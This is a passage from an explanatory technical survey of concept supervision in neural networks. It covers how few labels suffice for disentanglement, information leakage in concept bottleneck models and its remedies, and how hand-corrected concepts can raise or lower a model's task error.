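Locatello and colleagues trained more than 52,000 models to find out how few labels are enough. Most were variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code of a few numbers and then rebuild the image from it. Training penalizes codes that stray from independent standard normals, and this penalty is the same for every rotation of the code. The team used four datasets of simple object images with every factor recorded, and either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred labelled images made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of a dataset.

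They compared two ways of using the labels. One was to train 36 models without labels and then use the labels to choose the best. The other was to use the labels during training in an auxiliary loss, with each factor rescaled from 0 to 1. They used cross-entropy for this loss because squared error gave clearly worse results.

To compare the two, they repeatedly drew a dataset and a disentanglement score at random and checked which method came out on top. (One such score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more the best unit reveals about a factor than the second-best unit does.) With 100 exact labels, training on them won 70.5% of the time. The team then made the labels worse in ways that a hurried annotator might:

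| Type of label, 100 images | Wins for training on the labels |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Rounded to at most five values | 64.8% |
| 10% chance of a random value | 67.5% |
| Only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

With 1,000 images, the last figure rose to 62.6%. These are win rates, so they don't measure the size of the differences. Rounding and noise did little damage to either method, but leaving factors out did more. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling many factors roughly rather than a few precisely.

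Networks trained only on the labelled images did worse than networks that also used the unlabelled ones. This fits the rotation argument. A hundred labels are far too few to teach a network visual features, but they can be enough to choose between codes it could have learned without them.

The team also shuffled the order of each factor's values before training, which bears on Marconato and colleagues' second condition. After shuffling, the label for "medium" might be higher than the label for "large", for instance. A network could in principle still reach the minimum loss, and the disentanglement scores ignore order, but the results became much worse. Training on 100 shuffled labels beat choosing a model by the mutual information gap with correct labels in only 31% to 40% of comparisons. A few labels help more when their order matches how the factor actually varies.

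The conditions in these experiments were favorable. The factors varied independently, and the experimenters had a complete list of them, which nobody has for a street scene.

### Pairs and rankings

Some properties are hard to label but easy to compare. It would take some effort to define labels for styles of glasses, but not to collect pairs of photographs of different people wearing the same pair. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what three such kinds of supervision guarantee:

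- restricted labelling, which gives the values of some of the factors
- match pairing, which gives pairs of images that share a known factor
- rank pairing, which records which of two images has more of a factor

They prove that any of the three makes a unit *consistent* with its factor, meaning that if the unit is held fixed, the factor stays fixed in the images the model generates, however the other units vary. The proof assumes that every factor can be recovered from the image, and that the model exactly reproduces the joint distribution of the images and the extra information.

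None of the three ensures that changing a unit changes only its own factor, a property that Shu and colleagues call restrictiveness. Suppose the factors are curvature, brightness b and a third factor c, and only curvature has labels. The first unit can equal curvature exactly while the other two hold b and c rotated by an angle that grows with the curvature. For any given curvature, those two units are still independent standard normals, so the model fits the images and labels perfectly. But increasing the first unit while holding the other two fixed also changes the brightness of the generated scene.

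The remedy is to supervise every factor, because consistency for each one implies full disentanglement. Overlapping groups can reduce the supervision needed, because consistency for factors 1 and 2 as a group, and for factors 2 and 3 as a group, implies consistency for factor 2 alone.

Experiments with image generators mostly supported the theory. Unexpectedly, though, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across 864 models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, even though each model had received supervision for only one of them. Labelling a single factor therefore often works better than the theory gives reason to expect. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the models' inductive biases but don't explain why those biases have this effect. They also suspect that the correlation has misled other researchers into thinking that labels for one factor are sufficient.

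A more important limitation for readability is that match pairing shows only that two people wear the same glasses, not which style. Unlike rank pairing, it doesn't supply an order either, so the unit could number the styles arbitrarily, and someone would still have to look at examples to learn what each number means.

### When factors go together

In real data, factors are rarely independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that tall people tend to have long feet. Correlation makes the problem worse than the rotation argument suggests. The readable code and its rotations fit the data equally well when factors are independent, but the usual training objective scores a mixed code better than the readable one when they are correlated.

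The reason is that a standard variational autoencoder assumes independent units. If one unit stood for height and another for foot length, the model would generate far too many tall people with tiny feet. It fits the data better with one unit for overall size and another for whether the feet are long for the height. Träuble and colleagues prove that, when the true factors are correlated and the model assumes independent units, only an entangled code can fit the data perfectly. (They assume that a smooth, reversible map connects the factors to the units.)

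They tested this by making the size of an object correlate with the viewing angle in rendered images. They then scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the learned code, with lower scores being better. The pair scored 0.08 without the correlation and 0.38 with the strongest correlation. A typical pair of uncorrelated factors in those most strongly correlated models scored 0.09. The strongly correlated models the team inspected usually had the rotated code, with one unit following the line of the correlation and another running at right angles to it.

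The repair needed few labels. Träuble and colleagues found the two units that revealed most about the pair, fitted a linear regression from those units to the two true factors, and replaced the units with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, removing roughly 70% of the added entanglement. With a somewhat weaker correlation, the same number of labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, removing nearly 90%. Going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 made no difference, so a shortage of labels can't explain the entanglement that remained.

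A linear repair works when the mixing is close to a rotation of two units. It can fail when the correlation is spread over more units, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. Replacing the regression with a small neural network worked better in those cases. Träuble and colleagues also trained on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, and often got perfect disentanglement without labels for any factor's value.

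### A bound on the number of labels

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, calculate how many labelled images are enough. They make the strong assumption that an earlier stage of training has already recovered the true variables, though possibly in the wrong order and each on the wrong scale. Some methods can do this without concept labels, for example by using the order of frames in time or by assuming that variables and images are related in a particular way.

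The labels then have two jobs, to match each concept to its variable and to learn the scale. For each concept, Fokkema and colleagues run a regression on all the variables, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of irrelevant variables to zero. They then choose the one-to-one matching that gives the largest total coefficients. In the linear version, this many labelled images are sufficient:

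n ≥ 64c²σ² · [p + √(8p·log(d/δ)) + 8·log(d/δ)] / E²

Here d is the number of variables, σ is the noise in the labels, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and E is the accepted error in the coefficients. The number of terms used to describe how each variable relates to its concept is p, which is 1 for a simple rescaling. The factor c grows as the variables become more correlated.

The number of variables appears only inside a logarithm, so it has little effect on how many labelled images are needed. With p = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bracket comes to about 50 for 10 variables and 89 for 1,000. Using a hundred times as many variables therefore takes less than twice as many images, although each image now needs 1,000 labels. Noise has a larger effect, since doubling σ quadruples the number of images.

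The guarantee depends on a condition that real data would often fail to meet. When p = 1, the correlation between any two variables has to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. Fokkema and colleagues found that their method still worked with much higher correlations, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

They tested it on variables from three methods that learn without concept labels: DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE. One test used synthetic data with 10 variables, and the other used rendered images of 3D objects. The middle columns give the share of concepts that the linear version matched to the wrong variable, for different numbers of labelled images. The last column shows how well the matched variables predicted the concepts when the method had 10,000 labelled images, where 1 is a perfect score.

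| Data and source of variables | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Synthetic, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0.28 |
| 3D images, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.44 |
| 3D images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.48 |

The number of labels needed depends heavily on how well the earlier stage has separated the variables. On the synthetic data, 20 labelled images were enough to match concepts to one method's variables, while the other method still had 2% of concepts mismatched after 1,000. By 10,000 images, every concept in the second row had the right variable, but the last column shows that those variables predicted the concepts poorly, which limits the value of matching them correctly.

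The network of Koh and colleagues had no earlier stage that had already separated wing colour from beak shape, so it had to learn that separation from the labels too. We therefore can't conclude that a hundred labels would be enough for their 112 bird attributes.

### Wrong labels and machine-written labels

The type of error in a set of labels can matter more than the amount. If coin flips replace 10% of the pedestrian labels and the true probability of a pedestrian is p, the output that minimises cross-entropy is 0.9p + 0.05. This output is slightly off, but it still rises and falls with p, which may be why random noise did so little harm in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues. If an annotator instead marks every shop-window mannequin as a pedestrian, the unit will learn to detect both pedestrians and mannequins, and more labels from the same annotator won't correct the error.

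A network can also learn the wrong concept from correct labels. Fokkema and colleagues imagine one that learns "cow" from photographs taken in Switzerland, where cows tend to have mountains behind them. The unit meant to detect cows may detect mountains instead, even if every label is right. A few photographs of cows on a beach would help much more than a thousand more from Switzerland.

These problems matter more now that machines write many of the labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for concept bottleneck models. If no list of concepts is available, a language model writes one. A vision-language model then labels the images, either with similarity scores like those Tapli and colleagues used or by answering questions such as "Is the object orange?" This is cheap and often gives good final predictions, but the concepts tend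 to be less accurate than those learned from expert labels. The errors are also unlikely to be random, since the same model makes them each time.

One response is to keep only the labels that seem reliable. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask a language model for the features that identify each class (goldfish, for example) and use an object detector to look for them in the images. The detector gives each finding a confidence score. They choose the cut-off using a separate set of calibration images, with a statistical guarantee that three average losses will stay below limits the user sets. The guarantee holds if new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means they come from the same source in no special order.

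The three losses measure whether the chosen concepts resemble the image more than other classes' concepts do, whether they cover the full list for the class, and whether they differ from one another. None of them measures whether a label is true, so the guarantee is easy to misread. All three are computed from similarities between vectors, and all three tend to fall as the set of concepts grows. Stricter limits on the losses therefore lower the confidence cut-off and let in labels that the detector was less sure about. The method may well select a more useful set of concepts, but its guarantee doesn't protect against a detector that is confident and wrong.

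Debole and colleagues go back to experts, but have them label only a small subset of the images. A vision-language model computes a vector for each image, and similar images tend to have similar vectors even when the model's answer about a particular image is wrong. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these vectors to spread the experts' labels to the other images, giving more weight to nearby labeled examples and reporting more uncertainty where no labeled examples are close. A linear layer then predicts the class from the results. Researchers can also use the uncertainty to decide which concepts the experts should label next.

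On four datasets, this gave more accurate concepts than machine-written labels alone, even when experts labelled as little as 1% of the images, and accuracy kept improving as they labelled more. The approach works for much the same reason as the repair by Träuble and colleagues. A network trained on other data has already organised the images, and the experts' labels attach meanings to that organisation. Debole and colleagues measure disentanglement separately from accuracy, because a unit that predicts its own concept better doesn't always contain less information about other concepts.

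## How grounded messages come to carry unlabelled information

Ordinary training can unintentionally produce leakage, which is information in a message beyond what its labels define. For example, if engineers train the camera module and the controller jointly, the "pedestrian ahead" unit might come to output 0.99 for a pedestrian on a dry road and 0.90 for one on a wet road. Both values mean "yes", but the difference between them also gives the controller information about whether the road is wet.

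### Why the task loss rewards leakage

Suppose the human drivers in the training data brake at 6 metres per second squared for a pedestrian on a dry road, but only at 4 on a wet road, where hard braking could make the car skid. Half of the pedestrian images show wet roads, and the module's other three numbers don't indicate whether the road is wet. If the unit gives 0.99 in both cases, the controller's best single command is 5. This is off by 1 every time, so the average squared error is 1.

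If the unit outputs 0.99 on dry roads and 0.90 on wet ones, the controller can multiply the output by about 22.2, subtract 16 and treat a negative result as no braking. The command is then 6 on dry roads, 4 on wet roads and 0 when the unit's output is close to 0. This removes the task error.

The auxiliary loss does little to prevent this. Cross-entropy is 0.105 for an output of 0.90 and 0.010 for 0.99, so the wet-road code adds an average of 0.048 per pedestrian image. With λ = 1, the total loss on those images still falls by about 0.95. With λ above 21, this code would increase the total loss, but the network could switch to a finer one. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.98 add only 0.005 to the label loss, and the controller can recover the difference by multiplying by 200. Preventing that would take a λ above 197. A larger λ therefore shrinks the gap between the two outputs but may not close it,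 although noise and limits on the controller's weights will make very small gaps unusable.

Label accuracy doesn't change, because all these outputs are on the correct side of 0.5. The label loss rises slightly, but an output of 0.90 looks like ordinary uncertainty.

The unlabelled information may even reflect ordinary uncertainty. Spray and reflections make pedestrians harder to see, so a camera module trained only on labels could also give lower values on wet roads. Sequential training prevents the task loss from creating a code, but the controller can still learn to use one that already exists.

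Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the concept loss. It trains each part of the message to predict its concept, but doesn't penalise that part for carrying other information. In principle, the part could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Researchers define leakage using mutual information, I(A;B), the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) sets out two forms. In both, C is a concept's true label and Ĉ is what the network puts in the message for that concept.

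Task leakage occurs when a unit carries more information about the task's correct answer, Y, than its true label does, or I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). Suppose half of all images contain a pedestrian. The correct braking command is 0 for images without a pedestrian, and 4 or 6 equally often for images with one, so the uncertainty about the command is 1.5 bits. The true label removes 1 bit, because it separates braking from not braking. The leaky unit removes all 1.5 bits, so half a bit has leaked.

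Inter-concept leakage occurs when a unit carries more information about another concept than the unit's true label does, that is, when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). If pedestrians are equally common on wet and dry roads, the true pedestrian label carries no information about wetness. The leaky unit shows whether the road is wet whenever there is a pedestrian, which again amounts to half a bit of information.

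Both definitions compare totals, so errors can hide leakage. A unit that misses some pedestrians loses information about the braking command. If it loses as much as it gains from the wet-road code, the totals are equal even though the code is still there.

### The discovery of leakage

In 2021, two groups showed that accurate concept units could carry information beyond the concepts they were named for. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and found that a unit can predict its concept accurately while relying on features other than that concept's. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that when units take continuous values, the part of the network that makes the final prediction can extract information from them about other concepts or the task.

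In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) describe an experiment by Mahinpei on handwritten digits. The network had two units, trained with labels to detect whether an image showed a 4 or a 5. The researchers then gave it only the other eight digits and tried to predict from the two units' values whether each digit was odd or even. Both units should have output "no" every time, but their exact values predicted the answer significantly better than guessing.

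More labels for 4s and 5s would not have solved this. Marconato and colleagues argue that if the labelled and unlabelled properties are statistically related, a unit that matches its labelled property more closely will also reveal more about the others. This is a broader notion of leakage than the one in the inequalities, which exclude information that the true label would give anyway.

### How researchers measure it

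The easiest test for unlabelled information is to compare a network's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* does this with small pictures of clothing and eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover, because both are just "tops". A classifier given the true concepts got 60% of the pictures right, while a standard concept bottleneck model got 91%. The extra 31 points must have come from information that the labels don't define.

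This test only works when the concepts don't fully determine the answer. In the same study's bird data, the 112 concepts identify every species, so the true concepts give 100% accuracy, and no network could exceed that however much it leaked.

Almudévar and colleagues look for the leaked information directly. They withhold some known factors from the concept list and train two small classifiers to predict each withheld factor. One receives only the true concepts, and the other also receives the network's message. Their score is the share of uncertainty about the factor that the message removes beyond what the concepts already explain.

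On Shapes3D, a set of rendered images of simple objects, a standard concept bottleneck model removed 18% of the uncertainty about withheld factors relevant to the task, while an ordinary network without concept labels removed 46%. The labels made much less difference on photographs, where the two networks removed 18.5% and 19.8% on the CIFAR-10 dataset and both removed 3.8% on birds. The concept bottleneck model trained on Shapes3D also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, so pressure to perform the task can't be the only source of leakage.

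Skirzyński and colleagues used two published measures on their cartoon robots, for which they know every true concept. Concept-task leakage is the average task leakage of the concepts, and interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts have about each other. They trained four architectures on the incomplete list of robot parts:

| Architecture | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
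|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, and the probabilistic model represents it with a bell curve. Both leaked at least about twice as much as the standard model. The standard model's score isn't zero even though the team trained its concept detectors separately from its classifier, which fits the idea that uncertainty alone can cause leakage. These figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them may not mean much.

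The energy-based model measures as almost free of leakage only because it initially predicts the answer from its encoding of the image, which makes extra information in the concept units unnecessary. Almudévar and colleagues examined the internal representation of the same architecture on Shapes3D and found that it removed 47% of the uncertainty about the task-related withheld factors, far more than the standard model's did. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts.

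Skirzyński's team also tested whether a model needed the exact values of its concept outputs by replacing some of them with the model's own yes-or-no answers, which removes the decimals without changing any answer. On the affected robots, a standard bottleneck trained on correctly labelled concepts lost no accuracy, but bottlenecks trained on machine-written labels lost 5 to 11 percentage points. The latter had therefore been relying on information in the decimals.

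In the extreme case, the names of the concepts hardly matter. The linear models of Tapli and colleagues worked with random strings as concept names, and did about as well with vocabulary from Roman law.

### Rounding the concepts

The most obvious remedy is to round each unit to 0 or 1 before it reaches the controller. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.90 both become 1, which removes the wet-road code. A jointly trained network could still pass on unlabelled information by giving wrong answers where they are useful, but this would lower label accuracy, which an engineer could see.

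Rounding also removes information the task needed. On the clothing pictures, two models with rounded concepts scored 52% and 58%, compared with 91% for the standard model. The loss is small when the concepts cover the task well. With a more complete list of 11 clothing concepts, the same two models scored about 91% and the standard model 92%.

Rounding doesn't remove withheld information from the network's internal representation either, because it happens after the representation is computed. Almudévar and colleagues found about as much withheld information in the representations of models with rounded concepts as in those of standard ones. This matters for anyone who wants to interpret the representation, though not for a controller that receives only the rounded values.

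### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

GlanceNets tre
ats leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. In the digit experiment, the network had trained only on 4s and 5s, so its outputs for other digits had no defined meaning. A GlanceNet learns a typical message for each class, called a prototype, and also learns to rebuild the image from its internal code. It rejects an input if the message is too far from every prototype or the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. In Marconato and colleagues' illustration, a GlanceNet trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because the 3's message is far from both prototypes, and an 8 because it rebuilds the image badly.

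The network gives no answer for the inputs it rejects. Rejection also wouldn't help with the wet-road code, because wet roads are common in the training images, so the network would accept them as familiar. For familiar inputs, a GlanceNet relies on concept labels and a penalty that encourages disentanglement, as in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues. It also keeps uninterpretable factors in a separate part of the code, which it uses to rebuild the image but not to predict the answer.

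### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues add a loss that trains the network to make the unit predictable from the label, whereas the concept loss trains it to make the label predictable from the unit. For a yes-or-no concept, the unit's value before squashing has a target of 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and the added loss grows with the square of the distance from the target. A pedestrian on a wet road has the same target as one on a dry road, so any difference between the unit's values for the two adds to the loss.

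With a penalty on distance alone, the unit could still encode extra information in very small differences between values, as it could with the label loss. This method therefore also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value during training. A difference of 0.1 between wet and dry roads would barely increase the penalty, but the noise would prevent the controller from detecting it reliably. Together, the noise and the penalty limit how much information the unit can carry beyond its label, which is why this is called an information bottleneck.

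A multiplier, γ, sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about task-related withheld factors the message removed, and how often the network's final answer was right. MPI3D is another set of images of simple objects with every factor recorded. The model with rounded concepts predicts its concepts in sequence.

| Model | MPI3D: withheld information | MPI3D: accuracy | Shapes3D: withheld information | Shapes3D: accuracy | Birds: withheld information | Birds: accuracy |
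|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Rounded concepts | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the simple images, a strong penalty removed all the measured leakage, and task accuracy fell to about the level of the model with rounded concepts. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling only from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower task accuracy shows that the task predictions depend less on unlabelled information, so it isn't a flaw.

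Low leakage scores can be misleading, because a leak that looks negligible can still give the rest of the network all the information it needs. With low γ on Shapes3D, the message removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld factors, yet the network still got every answer right, as it had when the message removed 18.1%.

The penalty worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the highest γ only lowered the withheld information from 18.5% to 17.6%. Choosing γ is also hard in practice, because engineers have no labels for the information they want to remove. The paper suggests using other scores that need only the listed concepts, such as whether two units are more strongly correlated than their labels are.

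### Restricting which concepts can affect which answers

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* leaves the units continuous but limits which answers each one can affect. An expert draws a graph showing which concepts may affect each answer, and the network has no connections outside that graph. For instance, the "T-shirt" answer can depend only on "tops", so a hint about T-shirts hidden in the "shoes" unit can't affect it. The values of mutually exclusive concepts also have a fixed sum, so one can't rise unless others fall.

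The paper tests these parts separately on the incomplete clothing concepts. The network beat the 60% limit by 30 points when the graph restricted the links among concepts but connected every concept to every answer. Making the concepts mutually exclusive reduced this margin to about 8 points. When the graph also restricted the links from concepts to answers, accuracy fell to about 57%, below the limit.

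An expert has to know the graph in advance, which is difficult for many tasks. A surplus of zero also shows only that the network didn't beat the true concepts. The "tops" unit could still hold extra information that the classifier uses too poorly to get past 60%.

### Using captions as the message

The newest of these approaches uses captions instead of concept units. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use a frozen vision-language model to write captions for each image, usually five. A program replaces any class name or broader category with a neutral phrase such as "the object", because the captions could otherwise contain the answer. A separate text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone, and its errors can't change how the vision-language model writes them.

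Cagliyan and colleagues describe this design as free of leakage by construction. It does rule out the private codes that Dingeto found when a writer and a reader trained together. But the claim is true partly by definition, because without a list of concepts there is no label against which to measure extra information. A caption can mention the background, or describe an object wrongly in a way that is typical of its class, and the classifier can use either. A person can read every word the classifier receives, but that doesn't reveal which statistical patterns in the wording it relies on.

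The classifier can't recover anything the captions leave out, and engineers no longer have a fixed number for "pedestrian ahead" that they could monitor or set.

### The case for leakage

Nearly all these remedies treat leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga rejects that view, at least as a general rule, because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can list every useful concept in advance. If the list for classifying animals lacks "scales", no network limited to the listed concepts can identify reptiles reliably. An accurate network therefore needs information from outside the list, and user studies suggest that people are reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability.

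On this view, it is useful to distinguish harmful leakage from *benign leakage*, which must meet two conditions. First, the message must contain the information about the answer that the listed concepts leave out. Second, each concept's own contribution must stay in a known part of the message, so that someone can change the concept without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds another task loss, computed after replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values. This trains the network to combine correct concepts with whatever else is in the message.

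The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A network trained independently, with very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. Another network, which had the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers and the extra loss, identified 73.3%. The two networks predicted the concepts about equally well, with scores of 93.9 and 93.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

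Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the leaky network used the concepts in a similar way to the other network. For each species, the two networks' final layers shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights. Two networks that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the leaky network shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky network trained with that loss shouldn't count as interpretable if the other network does.

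Critics call leaky models uninterpretable but rarely say what would count as evidence. The usual measurements don't show a difference, and without an agreed definition of interpretability, nobody could prove the claim wrong. A partial explanation is still useful. Researchers who study trained networks already accept that activations contain far more than the named features, and they try to locate each concept rather than remove everything else.

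The argument from incompleteness is hard to dispute. The results in the table above show the same trade-off in reverse, since removing the extra information from MPI3D lowered accuracy by 75 points. But the bird experiment is weaker evidence about the pedestrian unit than it might seem. Its unlabelled information had 500 numbers of its own, which an engineer can at least see are there, so the network didn't have to encode that information in the decimals of a unit called "black wings".

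Comparing the five largest weights also leaves out a lot, because they can be nearly the same in two networks while hundreds of smaller weights decide many of the answers. The smaller weights evidently did so here, since the two networks differ by almost 26 points of accuracy. The 22 concepts can't explain those additional correct answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain the predictions of a network without leakage either. That seems wrong for a network that computes its answer from the true or rounded concepts alone, because the concepts account for each answer it gives, even though it makes more mistakes.

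Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful. When the list of concepts is incomplete, some leaky models' predictions hardly change when concepts are corrected, and a model may meet the two conditions and still not use its concepts. Networks may also use leaked information to exploit misleading correlations, but Espinosa Zarlenga treats this as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to address it.

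The two sides may be closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an extra component to hold the task-related information missing from the concepts, so that the named units could stay free of it. This is close to benign leakage, except that the designer chooses in advance where the extra information goes.

### Which uses tolerate leakage

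Leakage hardly matters if engineers add labels only to help the network learn, as Guan and colleagues did with their robot, because nobody is relying on the message to mean only what the labels define. A dashboard that shows a warning when the pedestrian unit goes above 0.5 is also fairly safe, because 0.90 and 0.99 both trigger it correctly.

Leakage is a serious problem when someone relies on the message to exclude certain information. A lender might want to show that its decisions depend only on listed concepts, such as income and existing debts. If the "stable income" unit also encodes an applicant's ethnicity, the list of concepts would hide the discrimination it was supposed to rule out. Even a small leak matters here, and the unit can leak ethnicity while still predicting the income label accurately. The lender would do better with rounded concepts, but would still have to check whether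 the errors in those concepts correlate with ethnicity.

Relying on leaked information is also risky when conditions change. Suppose the car trained only in daylight, and at dusk the pedestrian unit outputs 0.90 on a dry road because pedestrians are harder to detect. The controller has learned to associate 0.90 with a wet road, so it brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead of 6, and the car may stop too late even though the unit correctly detected the pedestrian.

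## Training and testing what a message does

A unit can match its label on every image even if the rest of the network does not use the unit. A probe cannot reveal this, and testing on ordinary images may not either. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output.

An intervention, such as setting the "pedestrian ahead" unit to 1 on an empty road, can show what a message does in the model, but not what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which often accompanies arthritis without causing it. Setting a model's "swollen knee" unit to 1 may rightly raise the predicted arthritis grade, although making a real knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.

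### Correcting a concept by hand

In a concept bottleneck model, an intervention can also correct a mistake. If a radiologist notices that the "bone spur" in an X-ray is an artefact of the image, she can change that concept's value, and the model recomputes the grade from the corrected list.

Koh and colleagues simulated this in 2020 by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. On the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model, the only one whose final part had trained on true values, was slightly worse than the others before any correction but did best when all ten concepts were replaced.

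Replacing a model's predicted concepts with the true ones doesn't always help. In a joint model with a weak concept loss (λ = 0.01 on the knee data), this correction slightly increased the error. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small network that computes the grade with a single linear layer, accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but correction became less effective, and they could not explain why. An engineer therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy before correction how much correction will help.

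In the bird experiment, the classifier in the sequential and joint models reads each unit's unsquashed sum, which has no natural value for "yes", so the team used the 95th percentile of the unit's values in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They corrected all the units for a property such as wing colour together, and only if that part of the bird was visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several properties. These results are optimistic because the team assumed that the person making the corrections never makes a mistake and that all birds of a species look alike.

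### When a true correction makes the answer worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections that make a model worse at its task. It defines harm as the rise in average task loss after someone replaces some of the predicted concepts with their true values. The models have unlabelled numbers alongside the concept units, a design that co-author Espinosa Zarlenga had defended earlier.

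The proof uses a small example. The right answer is C + 3U, where C is a labelled concept, U is a relevant factor that nobody labelled, and each is 0 or 1. (The 3 can be any number above 1.) The network has a unit for C and one unlabelled number, Z. It sets Z to 0 if the unit's value equals U, and to 1 if they differ. The final part of the network can then compute U by comparing Z with the unit's value.

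Suppose an image has C equal to 1 and U equal to 0, but the network wrongly predicts that C is 0. The predicted C equals U, so Z is 0. The final part correctly infers that U is 0 and answers 0, when the right answer is 1. If a person then corrects C to 1, Z stays at 0, so the final part wrongly infers that U is 1 and answers 4. The correction increases the error from 1 to 3. If the network gets C wrong 10% of the time, correcting every mistake raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9.

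This network exactly meets one of Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage, because the concept's own contribution stays in its unit. The other condition is that the unlabelled part hold everything the concepts leave out, and the network comes arbitrarily close to meeting it as mistakes about C become rarer. Verghese and colleagues point out that the harm can still be arbitrarily large, since the multiplier of 3 could be any larger number. But a larger multiplier also increases the variance of the right answers. As a share of that variance, the harm is always less than four times the rate of mistakes about C, so it shrinks toward zero in relative terms as the concept detector improves.

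The example requires that the list of concepts is incomplete, that the unlabelled numbers stay fixed during the correction, and that the final part has learned to use the concepts and these numbers together. A correction can also do harm when the list is complete. If someone sets "wing is black" to yes but leaves the mistaken "wing is brown" at yes, the final part receives a combination that may never have appeared in training.

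Verghese and colleagues then tested whether correcting concepts could harm trained models. They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, trained models on each list, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Less complete lists were associated with more harm. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, which trains the network with every concept set to its true value, correcting all 50 lowered the average task loss by 0.0019. Even then, in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its uncorrected level at some point.

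Their remedy is to train with only some of the concepts corrected. The training program corrects a random set of concepts, then corrects one more and penalises any resulting rise in the task loss. The penalty can change the unlabelled numbers and the final part, but it can't directly change the concept predictions. Adding it to Espinosa Zarlenga's loss lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%, though concept predictions were slightly less accurate than with ordinary training.

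Any rise counts as harmful here, so the high percentages reflect a problem that was common but usually small. They are also averages over many images, so a radiologist who corrects two concepts for one patient can't tell from them whether that patient's grade got better or worse.

### Copying a message from another run

Setting a unit by hand requires knowing which value to enter. If a network stores a sum across hundreds of unlabelled numbers, nobody knows which values stand for 9. An *interchange intervention* instead copies the values from a run in which the sum was 9, so the values always come from the network itself. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this may be the more natural kind of intervention for neural networks.

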